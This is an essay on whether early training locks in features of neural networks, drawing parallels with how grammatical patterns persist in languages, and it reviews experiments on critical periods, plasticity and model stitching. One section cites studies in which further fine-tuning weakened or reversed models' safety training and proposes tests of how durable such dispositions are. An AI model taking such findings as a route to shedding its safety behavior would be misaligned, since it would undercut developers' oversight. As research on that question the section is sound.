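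A sparse autoencoder is a network with features and a readout, so its instability is a small example of path dependence. When two autoencoders started with the same weights and trained on the same data in a different order, 30% of their features matched after 200 million activations, compared with 20% when their starting weights differed. The share was falling in the first case and rising in the second, so longer training might have closed the gap.

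Peng and colleagues compared embedding models from Google and Nvidia by running the same texts through both and looking for features that were active on the same texts. They could not match directions, because each network has its own axes. Of the roughly 131,000 features in each sparse autoencoder, 11,000 (about 8%) had a match with a correlation of at least 0.7, including features for mechanical bearings and trade tariffs. With a cutoff of 0.5, about 21% had a match. Some highly specific features are therefore common to both networks. The other features could lack a match because the networks differ or because of the sparse autoencoders themselves. To tell which, researchers would need the match rate for two sparse autoencoders of the same size on one network, measured in the same way.

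### What agreement would mean for lock-in

Finding the same features in different networks counts against lock-in only if several sets of features would work for the task. If networks with different early histories still learn the same set, early events did not decide the outcome.

Networks that differ only in their seed share much of their early experience because they train on the same text, and Schulz and colleagues' experiment with grammars suggests that early data can make runs more alike. Spanish and Italian similarly both have the N-pattern in their verbs because both descend from Latin, so their agreement does not show that no other pattern would work. Some features that look universal may therefore come from a shared start, and separate networks could all be locked into the same choice.

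Changing both the seed and the early data would help to distinguish these cases, provided that all the runs then train on the same data.

| Runs with different seeds | Runs with different early data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | The early differences tested have no lasting effect |
| Agree | Differ | Early data select the features, so networks may share one locked-in choice |
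| Differ | Agree or differ | Chance affects the features, and lock-in is possible |

The comparisons between language models cannot fill in this table, because the models' training data differed either throughout training or not at all. Clock arithmetic would be a good place to start, since the alternative features are known. Researchers could briefly reward ten networks for using frequency 5 and then train them normally. If all ten kept it, while networks trained without the reward settled on various frequencies, the ten would share a feature that other networks do equally well without. To rule out inertia, the researchers could then shift part of the computation to another frequency and check whether it moved back to frequency 5.

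## When early learning hinders later learning

If early features can lock in, training a network on the wrong material first should do harm that later training cannot undo. Such harm occurs in animals. A kitten with one eye covered early in life may never see properly with it, even after the cover comes off. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) asked whether neural networks also have critical periods, early stretches of learning when a temporary fault does permanent damage.

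### Blurred photographs

Their network learned to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. For the first part of training, they shrank each photograph from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. They then trained the network on sharp photographs for another 160 epochs, however long the blurred phase had lasted. Networks that had seen blurred photographs for more than about 40 to 60 epochs never caught up with a network that had seen only sharp ones, and the worst made about three times as many errors. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most damage at around epoch 30, while the networks were still improving quickly, and little or none late in training.

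The kind of fault also mattered. Replacing the photographs with random noise did less damage than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about cats or trucks, so lost training time cannot explain the damage from blur. More likely, the network had learned from the blurred photographs to ignore fine detail. Turning the photographs upside down or shuffling the labels had no lasting effect, so the network could still relearn a good deal after the first 60 epochs.

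Achille and colleagues measured the Fisher information of each layer's weights to find out where the damage lay. Changing a weight by a small amount δ changes the network's predictions roughly in proportion to Fδ², where F is that weight's Fisher information. The predictions therefore depend more on weights with high Fisher information. In networks trained only on sharp photographs, the middle layers mattered most. After 100 epochs of training on blurred photographs, the top layers mattered more, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after training switched to sharp photographs. If the blur ended earlier, the layers partly reorganised.

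The falling learning rate could explain some of this effect. It dropped by 3% per epoch, so a network that first saw sharp photographs at epoch 100 learned from them at about 5% of the original rate. Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, but that rate was only one-fiftieth of the usual starting value.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the main experiment but reset the learning rate to its starting value when the blur ended, which almost closed the gap. Higher new rates generally gave better final accuracy, while restarting at the low rate used in the earlier control widened the gap. Large updates might also undo a locked-in arrangement, so this result does not rule out lock-in. But small updates explain most of the damage, which removes the main reason to infer lock-in.

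### Filling in a table

Critical periods can also occur when the learning rate doesn't fall. Kleinman and colleagues, whose two-pathway model showed how one pathway can leave another with nothing to learn, also trained linear networks to complete a table with 100 rows and 100 columns. The networks saw 2,000 of the 10,000 entries and had to work out the rest. This was possible because the full table was the sum of only five patterns, each made by multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers.

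Some networks were first trained on a different table, made from ten patterns. The longer this first training lasted, the worse they later filled in the five-pattern table, even after 30,000 more epochs at a constant learning rate. Starting with a table made from two or five patterns did no harm, and neither did starting with the ten-pattern table when the networks were given 3,000 or 4,000 entries.

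A rough count suggests why. A table made of *r* patterns has r(200 − r) numbers that can vary freely, which gives 975 for five patterns and 2,079 for eleven. Eleven patterns are enough, in principle, to match 2,000 known entries while getting the others wrong. A network that already has ten patterns from its first task is close to such a solution, and once it fits the known entries, training has no remaining error to correct and so doesn't remove the extra patterns. With 4,000 known entries, the network would need 23 patterns to fit them all and still get the others wrong.

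The effect grew with depth. A one-layer network was unaffected, but only because it could not fill in the missing entries even without earlier training. Its error on the table was then 0.795, compared with 0.0001 for a three-layer network. Deep linear networks tend to favor a few strong components, which helps them with this task but also makes them keep strong patterns from an earlier one.

Kleinman and colleagues conclude that depth and the structure of the data are enough to produce critical periods, without ageing brain tissue or a particular network design. But these are not the main cause in every network, since the learning rate accounted for most of the loss in the image networks. The table experiment also falls short of lock-in, because the old patterns survived only where the new data did not contradict them.

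### Weights that hold each other at zero

The closest case to mutual reinforcement comes from Zilly, Achille and colleagues (2021), in *On Plasticity, Invariance, and Mutually Frozen Weights in Sequential Task Learning*. They studied weights that affect the output only when multiplied together. Suppose that three such weights, *a*, *b* and *c*, give the output *abc*, that the remaining error is *e*, and that weight decay has strength λ. Then

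a′ = bce − λa

and the same holds for *b* and *c* with the letters exchanged. If all three weights are zero, none of them gets a gradient, as with a feature whose readout weight is 0.

Suppose that the correct output is 1 and λ is 0.01. If we raise *a* to 1 and leave the others at zero, *b* and *c* still get no gradient, and weight decay brings *a* back to zero. If we instead raise all three to only 0.1, each grows at a rate of about 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009, and the weights keep growing until the output is nearly correct. The network therefore returns to the frozen state after a large change to one weight, but not after a small change to all three. In the two-part model of lexicon and morphology, this pattern is the sign of mutual support.

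Zilly and colleagues found such sets in ordinary image networks. The sets appeared in the first layers soon after training began and grew in number as it continued, but only when weight decay was fairly strong. Resetting the frozen weights improved later learning on several image tasks, provided the new task had enough data. A useful control would be to reset only one weight in each set of three, which should not help if the weights hold each other at zero.

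The parallel with a grammar that keeps an unusual pattern is limited, because here the network continues to lack a feature. Frozen weights also cannot explain critical periods in general. Achille and colleagues found critical periods without any weight decay, and these were shorter and sharper than the ones with it.

### English before Python

Language models normally benefit from earlier training, but there are exceptions. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, compared transformers that learned Python code from scratch with others that had first learned from ordinary text. When Python data was scarce, the text helped enormously. A model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python did about as well as an untrained model would have done with 1,000 times as much. The researchers expressed the value of pretraining as the extra Python data it was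 worth:

extra data = k × D^0.18 × N^0.38

Here *D* is the amount of Python data, *N* is the number of weights, and *k* is a constant. When the amount of Python data grows 10 times, the amount of extra data that pretraining is equivalent to grows only about 1.5 times, so the relative value of pretraining falls quickly.

The formula holds only while data is scarce. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, models with 1 million weights did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained. Small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that brings a model of their size close to its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification. They had not tuned the training settings for this purpose, and said that better settings might remove the effect and that large models might behave differently. They showed that pretraining can be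 a bad starting point for a very small model, but did not establish why.

### The cost of very long pretraining

Later models are much larger, but they also train on far more text. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in OLMo-1B's pretraining to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the one at 2.3 trillion on a test of instruction following, and about 2% worse on several general tests. Its performance was level with that of a checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens. OLMo models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

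The cause seems to be almost the opposite of lock-in. Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million weights for different lengths of time, then added random noise of the same size to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its error. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also raised error more in models that had trained longer. Longer training had made these models more fragile, whereas a locked-in arrangement would recover from a disturbance.

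A two-layer linear network shows how early learning can hinder later learning. Learning a component of strength *s* removes an error of *s*², but noise in the weights then disturbs that component and adds an error of *cs*, where *c* depends on the amount of noise. If *c* is 0.5, learning a component of strength 2 removes an error of 4 and adds 1, while learning one of strength 0.3 removes only 0.09 and adds 0.15. Networks learn strong components first, so longer pretraining eventually teaches them weak components that add more error than they remove once something disturbs the weights.

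Pretraining settings affect how well a model performs after fine-tuning. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights and either lowered the learning rate towards the end, as developers usually do, or kept it constant. Lowering it could give a better model at the end of pretraining but a worse one after fine-tuning. It also made the error rise more steeply when the weights changed, which fits Springer and colleagues' account.

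*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Plasticity is a network's capacity to learn new things after earlier training. In one experiment, the researchers pretrained nine models with 1 billion weights each, using three strengths of weight decay and three learning rates. They then fine-tuned each model on six sets of reasoning problems. At every learning rate, stronger weight decay improved results after fine-tuning, and the best model before fine-tuning was not always the best afterwards. So although weight decay can freeze weights in an image network, it seems to make language models easier to adapt.

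### Learning a second language

People usually find a new language harder to master after childhood, and adults who emigrate rarely forget their first one. Some researchers attribute both facts to the maturing brain. Others think learning itself reduces plasticity, in which case a language model should show the same effects.

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested whether learning one language first makes a second harder to learn. They trained some GPT-2 and RoBERTa models on German or Finnish first and then English, and others on both languages together. Training made six passes over 600 million tokens of each language. The models that learned English second did as well as the bilingual ones or slightly better. Even 48 passes over the first language did not make English harder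 to learn. The models also forgot their first language rapidly once training on it stopped.

Constantinescu and colleagues then created a critical period artificially. When the second language began, they added a penalty for changing weights that had mattered for the first:

total error = error on the second language + λ Σ F(w − w*)²

Here w* is a weight's value at the end of training on the first language, and *F* is its Fisher information. With this penalty, the models kept more of their first language and learned the second less well. Preserving the first language completely raised the error on the second by about 1.5 nats. Ordinary training has no such penalty, so even weights that are important to the first language are free to change.

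In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) found a similar result in speech models. They trained models on recordings of adults talking to children in Japanese or French, then switched to English at one of ten points. They tested whether the models could tell, for instance, that a recording of *dig* matched another speaker's *dig* and not *dog*. Models that switched later did at least as well as those that switched earlier. None did as well as a model trained only on English, and the shortfall was largest when training in the first language had been brief. Earlier learning did hinder later learning, but the harm shrank with more first-language training, whereas a critical period would make it grow. The switched models also went through an extra round of training, which may explain part of the shortfall.

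These experiments are good evidence that learning one language does not by itself prevent a model from learning another. They are weaker evidence about individual features, because a model could learn English well while keeping some of the internal structure it learned from German. Constantinescu and colleagues also began the second language with a new optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into updates, which might have restored some plasticity.

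### Why learning slows down

In continual learning, a network learns one task after another, and it often gets worse at learning new ones. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. According to Springer and colleagues' review, most of this work used small models or reinforcement learning, and researchers have attributed the problem to inactive units, large weights, a decline in the number of independent features, and a sharply curved error surface. The table compares several causes, including two from the experiments above.

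| Cause | Why later learning suffers | Do parts hold each other in place? |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive units | A common type of neuron outputs 0 for any negative input. If its input is always negative, its weights get no gradient. | No. The neuron stays inactive whatever its readout does. |
| Large weights | A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. | No |
| A decayed learning rate | Every update is small. | No |
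| Steep curves in the error | Updates large enough to teach the new task damage what the network already does. | Not necessarily |
| Mutually frozen weights | Each weight gets no gradient while the others are zero. | Yes |

Pawlak trained networks first on 1,000 photographs and then on the full set of 50,000. They ended with lower accuracy than networks trained on the full set throughout, and the drop was larger than the one from blur. Resetting the learning rate removed the drop entirely. Loss of plasticity is therefore poor evidence for the linguistic kind of lock-in unless researchers have identified the cause.

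### When early material helps

Early training can also make later learning easier. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic before about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Each logic exercise gave some premises and a conclusion, and the model had to produce the next step of the proof. The model reached 80% accuracy on a set of language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model trained without the logic needed. By the end it averaged 87.4%, while the model trained without the logic averaged 77.3%.

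Other artificial material helped less. Models first trained on matching brackets ended at 80.3%, and models first trained on exercises such as sorting ended at 76.8%. Logic's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of the models pretrained on artificial material reached 80%. All the models did about equally well on a broad test of grammar, and logic improved the prediction of ordinary text by only about 1%.

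The model's internal organisation stayed different throughout the 100 billion tokens. Its activations varied along fewer directions, and its middle layers were less similar to the ordinary model's than those of the other two models were. This is evidence that early data can select a lasting internal arrangement, although a control with the same logic exercises late in training would be needed. Cheng and colleagues also replaced the model's input and output layers when they switched to text, because logic and English use different symbols. The original output layer therefore did not keep the arrangement in place, though the layers in between could still have supported each other.

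Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, studied how early training data affects later forgetting. In one experiment, models with 135 million weights trained on web text, then on text about music until they stopped improving, and finally on text about chemistry. The researchers varied how much of the music text they mixed into the web text. This made almost no difference to how well the models predicted music text just before the chemistry training, but models that had seen more of the music text early forgot less of it afterward. Early mixing also reduced forgetting when instruction following replaced music, and in models with 1 billion weights.

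These models had seen more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues also ran a version in which every model saw each music text exactly once, either early or late. Moving more of the music text into the early stage made the models worse at music before the chemistry training and better at it afterwards, so timing matters even when the amount of data is fixed. The researchers suggest that early mixing gives a skill its own specialised features, which later training is less likely to disturb.

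Forgetting also decreased when they used dropout during the music stage. Dropout switches off random units at each step, which discourages units from relying on specific other units. If a skill lasted because its parts depended on each other, we might expect dropout to make it less durable. The opposite result suggests that a skill can become durable in other ways, such as by having redundant units.

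### What makes early choices bind

Whether early learning hinders later learning depends most clearly on how strongly the later data contradicts what the network has learned. A model that has learned only German predicts English badly, so almost every English sentence produces a large error, and training changes the model to reduce it. The surplus patterns in Kleinman and colleagues' tables produced no error on the known entries, so training did not remove them. Early learning therefore hinders later learning most when it leaves the network with a wrong solution that still works on nearly all of the new data.

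Achille and colleagues found that blur early in training did more lasting damage in networks with more layers, and depth had the same effect in the linear networks. But deep language models learned a second language without difficulty, so depth alone does not make early learning hinder later learning.

Spare capacity seems to make early learning less likely to hinder later learning. Ossification appeared in the smallest transformers, and very long pretraining harmed the OLMo model with 1 billion weights but not the ones with 7 billion. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that capacity may also explain why older studies, which used tiny networks, found that early words became entrenched. No one has isolated capacity in these comparisons, though, because a larger model trained on the same text also gets less text per weight.

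The starting weights and the learning rate determine how easily a network can leave its first solution. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* shows that, in a simple linear network, smaller starting weights in the earlier layers let the network both reuse and refine its pretrained features. The same settings also mattered in experiments with image networks.

Replay, which mixes old data into later training, preserves early learning without making the weights rigid. In the second-language experiments, it prevented the models from forgetting their first language. It made English, the second language, slightly harder for GPT-2 to learn and slightly easier for RoBERTa, so retaining the first language did not always make the second harder to learn.

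### Honesty, refusals and later corrections

The same questions apply to a model's dispositions, such as whether it answers honestly or refuses dangerous requests. Developers often train these after pretraining. Feng and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Yang and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues, in which further training on other data or goals quickly weakened or reversed safety behavior. In 2025, Maini and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues instead proposed making models safer by filtering the pretraining data and adding to it. Sam and colleagues found in 2026 that such changes work better the earlier in pretraining they begin.

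Together these studies suggest that dispositions last longer when a model acquires them early. However, they don't isolate the effect of timing, because the early interventions also changed the content and amount of the training data. Feng and colleagues held the amount constant, but their study was about music. Repeating their design with examples of honest answers or refusals would show whether the result carries over.

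It is also unclear whether a model that loses its safety training is returning to an earlier disposition or merely forgetting the training. To test this, researchers could pretrain two models to have opposite dispositions, give both the same safety training until they behaved alike, and then fine-tune both on something unrelated, such as chemistry. If each model returned to its own original disposition, pretraining would probably have locked it in. If both only became less consistent, forgetting would explain the change.

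When developers check a model midway through training, the main problem is that they can't infer much from its good behavior about how long that behavior will last. The models in Feng and colleagues' experiment were equally good at music until training on chemistry exposed the difference between them. *Similar Models Learn Differently* also found differences between matched models after further training. A better check would be to copy the checkpoint, fine-tune the copy on unrelated data and test it again. This can take little compute, since the chemistry stage used only about 2% as many tokens as pretraining. Even then, the result may not hold for the final model, because later training can replace the mechanism behind a behavior.

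Correcting a fault midway through training also takes more than correcting the data. If the learning rate has already fallen, the model may barely respond to the corrected data, as happened with the networks trained on blurred photographs. Raising the rate again helps, but it changes everything else the model has learned. Some faults are also hard to see in an overall score. When Pawlak blurred only some classes of photograph early in training, the final networks often mistook clear photographs of other classes for the classes that had been blurred, even though overall accuracy remained high. Resetting the learning rate was less effective against this error.

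A penalty on changing important weights, like the one in the second-language experiments, could protect a good disposition from later training. But it would equally protect any fault the developers had missed, and make it harder to correct once they found it. Mixing examples of the desired behavior into the rest of training avoids that problem, because developers can change the examples when they discover a fault.

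## Whether the comparison with grammar holds

Developers can keep a model's behavior in place with a penalty or a steady supply of examples. In the linguistic explanation nobody has to do this, because vocabulary and morphology hold each other in place. The same explanation works for a neural network only if five premises are true:

1. A feature and its readout are worth more together than apart.
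2. Other arrangements would do the job as well.
3. Early events select one of them.
4. Leaving that arrangement requires changing the feature and the readout together.
5. Training does not supply that joint change.

### From fit to lock-in

The claim that a feature and its readout are more useful together than apart has the best support. If the output is *ab*, where *a* is the feature's weight and *b* is the readout's, either weight is useless while the other is 0. Parts of real networks also have to match. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) points out that one network's lower layers will not work under another's upper layers, even if the two networks differ only in the order of their neurons. Languages can be less strict about which parts must occur together. In Tagalog, for example, the root *hawak*, 'hold', can be used in a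 sentence without any voice affix.

Workable alternatives clearly exist in clock arithmetic, where different networks succeed using different frequencies. They are harder to establish in language models, since attention heads in different layers may carry out the same algorithm. Early selection has good support in image networks, where a tiny disturbance changes the outcome only if it comes early. The evidence is weaker for larger language models, because the predictions of models trained from different seeds slowly come to agree again.

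Whether leaving an arrangement requires a joint change depends on what lies between it and the alternative. Suppose a network can mark plural with either +1 or −1, as long as the readout follows the same convention. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) then both give the correct output of 1. Switching only *a* gives −1. Changing both weights gradually doesn't help, because the output has to pass through 0 on the way, where the network makes its full error. The network can still rescale the two weights in step, as the linear autoencoder can, so a close fit blocks some changes and not others. (The signs stand in for a more substantial choice here, since flipping both makes no difference to what the network can do.)

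### Changing every weight at once

Gradient descent updates every weight at every step, whereas speakers change a language piecemeal. In Corsican, for example, 'I go' got a new vowel first, and the subjunctive followed. This difference is the main objection to the last premise, because changing several parts together might be routine for a network even if it is difficult for speakers.

One reply is that simultaneous changes need not be coordinated. The gradient for each weight measures the effect of changing that weight while all the others stand still. When a feature and its readout both change, the output changes by

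(a + Δa)(b + Δb) − ab = bΔa + aΔb + ΔaΔb

When both weights in a product ab change, the gradient accounts for bΔa and aΔb but not for ΔaΔb. Suppose both weights are 1 and the correct output is 3. Going by the gradient, raising each weight by 1 should add 2 to the output and give 3, but the result is 2 × 2 = 4. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) describes a related problem in deep networks. Each layer's inputs shift as the layers before it change, so training needs lower learning rates and takes longer.

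This reply is weaker when the steps are small. Raising each weight by 0.1 gives 1.21, close to the 1.2 that the gradient predicts. Abreu and Kakade (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, also found that coordinating layers speeds up training only a little. They trained transformers of up to 150 million weights with a computation-heavy method that uses the curvature of the error to choose each step. It needed 5.4 times fewer steps than strong standard methods, and a version that ignored the links between layers did nearly as well. However, they measured how fast the error fell, not whether a network could move from one arrangement to another.

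A better reply is that gradient descent makes only changes that help immediately. At (1, 1), no small step towards (−1, −1) reduces the error, so updating both weights at once doesn't help. Training can make the small matching adjustments that keep two parts compatible, but not a joint change that helps only once it is complete. A large random disturbance might still move the network from one solution to the other, as contact with another language may have shifted the Philippine voice system.

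### A new arrangement beside the old

A large network may not have to cross that gap. It can use spare neurons to build a second pathway, with both signs negative, and gradually shift the computation to it. The output stays at 1 if the old and new pathways contribute 0.9 and 0.1, then 0.5 each, then 0.1 and 0.9. Something similar seems to have happened in Pythia-1b, where neurons began to act through a new attention head while the model kept choosing the right verb.

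But languages also keep old and new forms side by side. *From Weared to Wore* (Hare and Elman, 1993) describes how, by the thirteenth century, many English verbs that formed the past tense by changing a vowel had acquired a second past tense with an ending. Speakers used both for a long time. Most of these verbs eventually lost the vowel change, but *sink* and *take* lost the ending instead.

Old and new arrangements can coexist in both grammars and neural networks, so lock-in depends on whether the new one has an advantage while it is still small. A verb's new regular past tense works the first time someone uses it, because listeners already know the ending. A new voice system might be harder to introduce one verb at a time if it also depends on how the language marks doers and possessors.

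In a network, the new pathway gets almost no gradient while the old one is working. Weight decay can make the move harder still. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, which for a pathway of *D* equal weights that contributes *u* is

D × u^(2/D)

At depth 2, two half-strength pathways incur the same weight-decay penalty as one at full strength. The penalty is 26% higher at depth 3 and 41% higher at depth 4. A depth-2 network with spare capacity can therefore shift gradually from one pathway to another without increasing the penalty, although nothing pushes it to do so. In deeper pathways, the penalty rises partway through the same shift, creating a barrier. Either situation is possible in a full-sized network, where neurons serve many tasks at once.

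### Learning the language again

A feature lasts in a network as long as nothing changes its weights, but a grammar lasts only if each generation of children rebuilds it from the limited speech they hear. A Romance verb pattern that is 2,000 years old has passed through about 80 generations. Faithful copying might explain its survival, but something like a network's unchanging weights could not.

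Researchers call the process iterated learning when each learner's output becomes the next learner's data. The limited data form a bottleneck. If a verb makes up a share *p* of the *N* verbs that a child hears, the chance that the child never hears it is

(1 − p)^N

A learner who hears 10,000 uses of verbs has a less than 0.01% chance of never hearing a verb that makes up one in 1,000 uses, but a 37% chance of never hearing one that makes up one in 10,000. An irregular form of the rarer verb would have only about a 10% chance of being passed down through five learners in a row. Its chance would be higher in a real community, because a child who misses it can learn it later from someone else.

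Hare and Elman's 1993 paper reported experiments similar to their 1995 ones, in which networks learned verb forms from their predecessors' output. In the 1993 experiments, they used 327 Old English verbs with regular endings and 106 with vowel changes, and stopped training each network after 15 passes through the data. Only three of the 28 vowel-changing verbs that appeared at least twice per pass became regular over nine generations of networks.

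Whether a rare verb kept its vowel change depended on which other verbs it resembled. In the class of *drink* and *string*, whose members sound alike, six of nine rare verbs kept the change. Rare verbs in small classes with no common sound lost it almost immediately. The stronger classes also attracted 11 regular verbs in the first five generations, much as *wear* acquired *wore* by analogy with *bear* and *tear*. The verbs supported one another, but this did not produce lock-in. When the researchers made regular verbs more frequent from the fifth generation on, even the best-supported classes lost members.

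In *On the Diachronic Stability of Irregularity in Inflectional Morphology*, Cotterell, Kirov and colleagues used more capable networks and modern English verbs. The table shows the share of irregular forms that still matched the original.

| How often the networks saw each form | First generation | Third generation |
|---|---|---|
| As often as in real text | 96.9% | 100% |
| Equally often | 39.2% | 34.0% |
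| Real frequency for the tested forms, shuffled for others | 95.3% | 94.0% |

Frequency clearly matters. With equal frequencies, most of the loss happened in the first generation, and later networks copied their predecessors almost perfectly. The last row suggests that irregular verbs also depend on related verbs, as *underwent* depends on *went*, but the evidence is weak. Cotterell and colleagues tried only one way of shuffling the frequencies, and the paper still contains a drafting note that some results "look fishy". The rise from 96.9% to 100% is odd because it means lost irregular forms came back.

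Real languages show a similar link between frequency and irregularity. *Morphological Irregularity Correlates with Frequency* (2019) found that the correlation is much more robust for whole paradigms than for individual forms. This could be because the forms of a verb help preserve one another, but a shared stem could produce the same result.

### Being understood

Speakers also keep a shared grammar because they need to understand each other, so a speaker who adopts a new system alone gains little. A single network has no community of speakers, but a feature with several readouts is in a similar position to that speaker.

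Suppose a feature and its three readouts each have a weight of 1, and each output should be 1. If the feature flips to −1, every output has an error of 2. The three readouts push the feature back at a rate of 6, while each readout moves to match the new sign at a rate of only 2, so the feature flips back. If one readout flips instead, the other two keep the feature positive, and the readout that changed flips back. With only one readout, the weight with the larger magnitude keeps its sign.

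So a widely used feature should resist change for much the same reason as a widely shared convention. But a single training process adjusts the feature and all its readouts to reduce the same error, while speakers learn separately, with no shared error to reduce.

### Models trained on other models' output

Training a new model on an older model's text is closer to how people learn a language, because the new model has to learn everything again from a limited sample. The language models that wrote *goed* and *swimmed* by the tenth generation gradually lost irregular forms, as spoken languages do. Fine-tuning an existing model on such text is a weaker parallel, because the model starts from weights that are already trained.

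Developers can also keep adding text that people wrote before any of these models existed, whereas children rarely hear their distant ancestors speak. Suppose each generation of models preserves 90% of the irregular forms in its training text. After ten generations about 35% remain, and in the long run none do. But if one-fifth of every generation's training text is the original human text, the share of irregular forms that survive settles at about 64%.

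Even when a pattern in the text survives, the representation behind it may not. For example, a network that does clock arithmetic with 150° per hour gives the same answers as one that uses 30° per hour, so a student network trained only on its teacher's answers could learn either method, whichever the teacher used. The teacher's full list of scores does reveal the method. For 9 + 5, both networks give 2 the highest score, but the runners-up are 7 and 9 at 150° per hour and 1 and 3 at 30° per hour.

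An experiment could therefore train one group of students on the answers and another on the scores. If only the second group tended to adopt the teacher's frequency, that would mean internal arrangements can pass between generations, but only through outputs that carry traces of them. Neither group would have to communicate with other models, so the experiment would still lack the pressure to be understood, which helps keep a grammar stable. Researchers could add that pressure by training several models to exchange messages and rewarding successful communication.

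### Joining parts of two networks

Languages acquire new parts by borrowing. Their existing structure affects whether a borrowed pattern becomes productive, as Souag argues for the Arabic comparative. The nearest counterpart in networks is model stitching. Researchers take the lower layers of one trained network and the upper layers of another, freeze both, and train a single simple layer to translate between them.

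Bansal and colleagues stitched together image networks that had started from different random weights. At every layer they tried, stitching raised the error rate by at most about 3 percentage points. Stitched networks with an untrained lower half did much worse, so the stitching layer alone could not explain the result. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) also matched networks from different starting weights with a single stitching layer.

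In another test, Bansal and colleagues put lower layers from the 160th pass of training under upper layers from the 80th. The combined network performed better than the 80-pass network. The older readouts could therefore use improved features after a simple translation, which suggests that features can develop and still work with existing readouts. If this is typical, a network may often be able to leave an arrangement with less joint change to its features and readouts than the argument for lock-in requires.

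Language models fit together less well, at least across sizes. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used a stitching layer to join a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. When the lower layers came from the larger model, the error was 8–17% higher than the smaller model's. When they came from the smaller model, the error was 11–39% higher than the larger model's. Part of these increases reflects the smaller models' limits. The researchers also trained the stitching layer to match activations rather than to predict text, so a better layer might exist.

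Chen and colleagues also transferred single directions, including ones that make a model answer in a particular language. These worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Some material also transferred much better than the rest in the case of the Arabic comparative, but the study did not establish whether the receiving model's own structure explained the differences between languages.

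Successful stitching does not prove that two networks have the same features. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to recognize handwritten digits and another to recognize patches of color. They joined the color network's lower layers to the digit network's upper layers with a stitching layer, which they trained on the patches. The combined network labeled every patch correctly, although the patches contained no digits. Even artificial activations made of random noise worked, as long as the noise formed a separate cluster for each class. The stitching layer only had to learn, for instance, to turn the activations for "red" into activations that the upper layers classify as a 0.

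Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) developed a stricter test in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. Starting from noise, they generated images that the first network represents almost exactly as it represents real photographs. They then trained the stitching layer on these images to reproduce the second network's responses, and tested the result on real photographs. If the first network ignores shape, the generated images need not have the right shapes, so a second network that relies on shape responds to them differently and the two networks no longer match. The test separated networks that used different cues, and showed that ordinary networks and networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images are less alike than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

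These results limit the comparison with borrowing. The digit network's upper layers could use almost any material once researchers had trained a translator, whereas Domari speakers use many Arabic comparatives but do not apply the Arabic template to native Domari adjectives. Because the layers were frozen, the results also cannot show whether a network would keep what it had borrowed.

### Changing one part, then both

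The most direct test of mutual support would be to change a feature alone, its readout alone, and then both. Researchers could start with a small clock-arithmetic network that uses 150° per hour and edit its weights to use 30°. If they changed only the feature, 9 + 5 would give 60°, which the old readout would read as 10 o'clock. They would then resume training on the original data.

| Part changed to 30° per hour | If the parts hold each other in place | If 150° is simply better | If the updates are too small |
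|---|---|---|---|
| Feature only | Feature returns to 150° | Feature returns to 150° | Mismatch remains |
| Readout only | Readout returns to 150° | Readout returns to 150° | Mismatch remains |
| Both | Both stay at 30° | Both return to 150° | Both stay at 30° |

The first two predictions assume that the unedited part is stronger. Otherwise it may change to match the edited part, so researchers should repeat each edit at several strengths. They should also make equally large random changes to both parts. If the network settled at 30° after the matched change but not after the random ones, the fit between the parts would explain the result better than the amount of damage would. If the network also returned to 30° after a further small push, that would rule out inertia.

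Researchers should also test partial damage, as the two-part model suggests. With a competing pathway present at 30°, they could weaken the feature by a fixed amount and vary only the strength of its readout. If mutual support holds, the old pathway should recover when its readout is intact and weaken further when its readout is weak.

Researchers could flip the directions of several features in a language model and count the training steps each takes to flip back. Features with more readouts should flip back sooner, and their readouts should change less. For a fair comparison, each flip would have to raise the model's error by the same amount, since a larger error alone would speed up the repair.

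Stitching could provide a further test if researchers then unfroze the whole network and kept training it. If the receiving network's readouts hold its features in place, the borrowed layers should move towards the ones they replaced, even though the stitched network already works. If the upper layers adapt to the borrowed ones instead, or neither half changes much, the readouts are not holding the features in place. As a control, researchers could keep training the translating layer with the upper layers frozen, to show how much of the movement comes from the translator alone.
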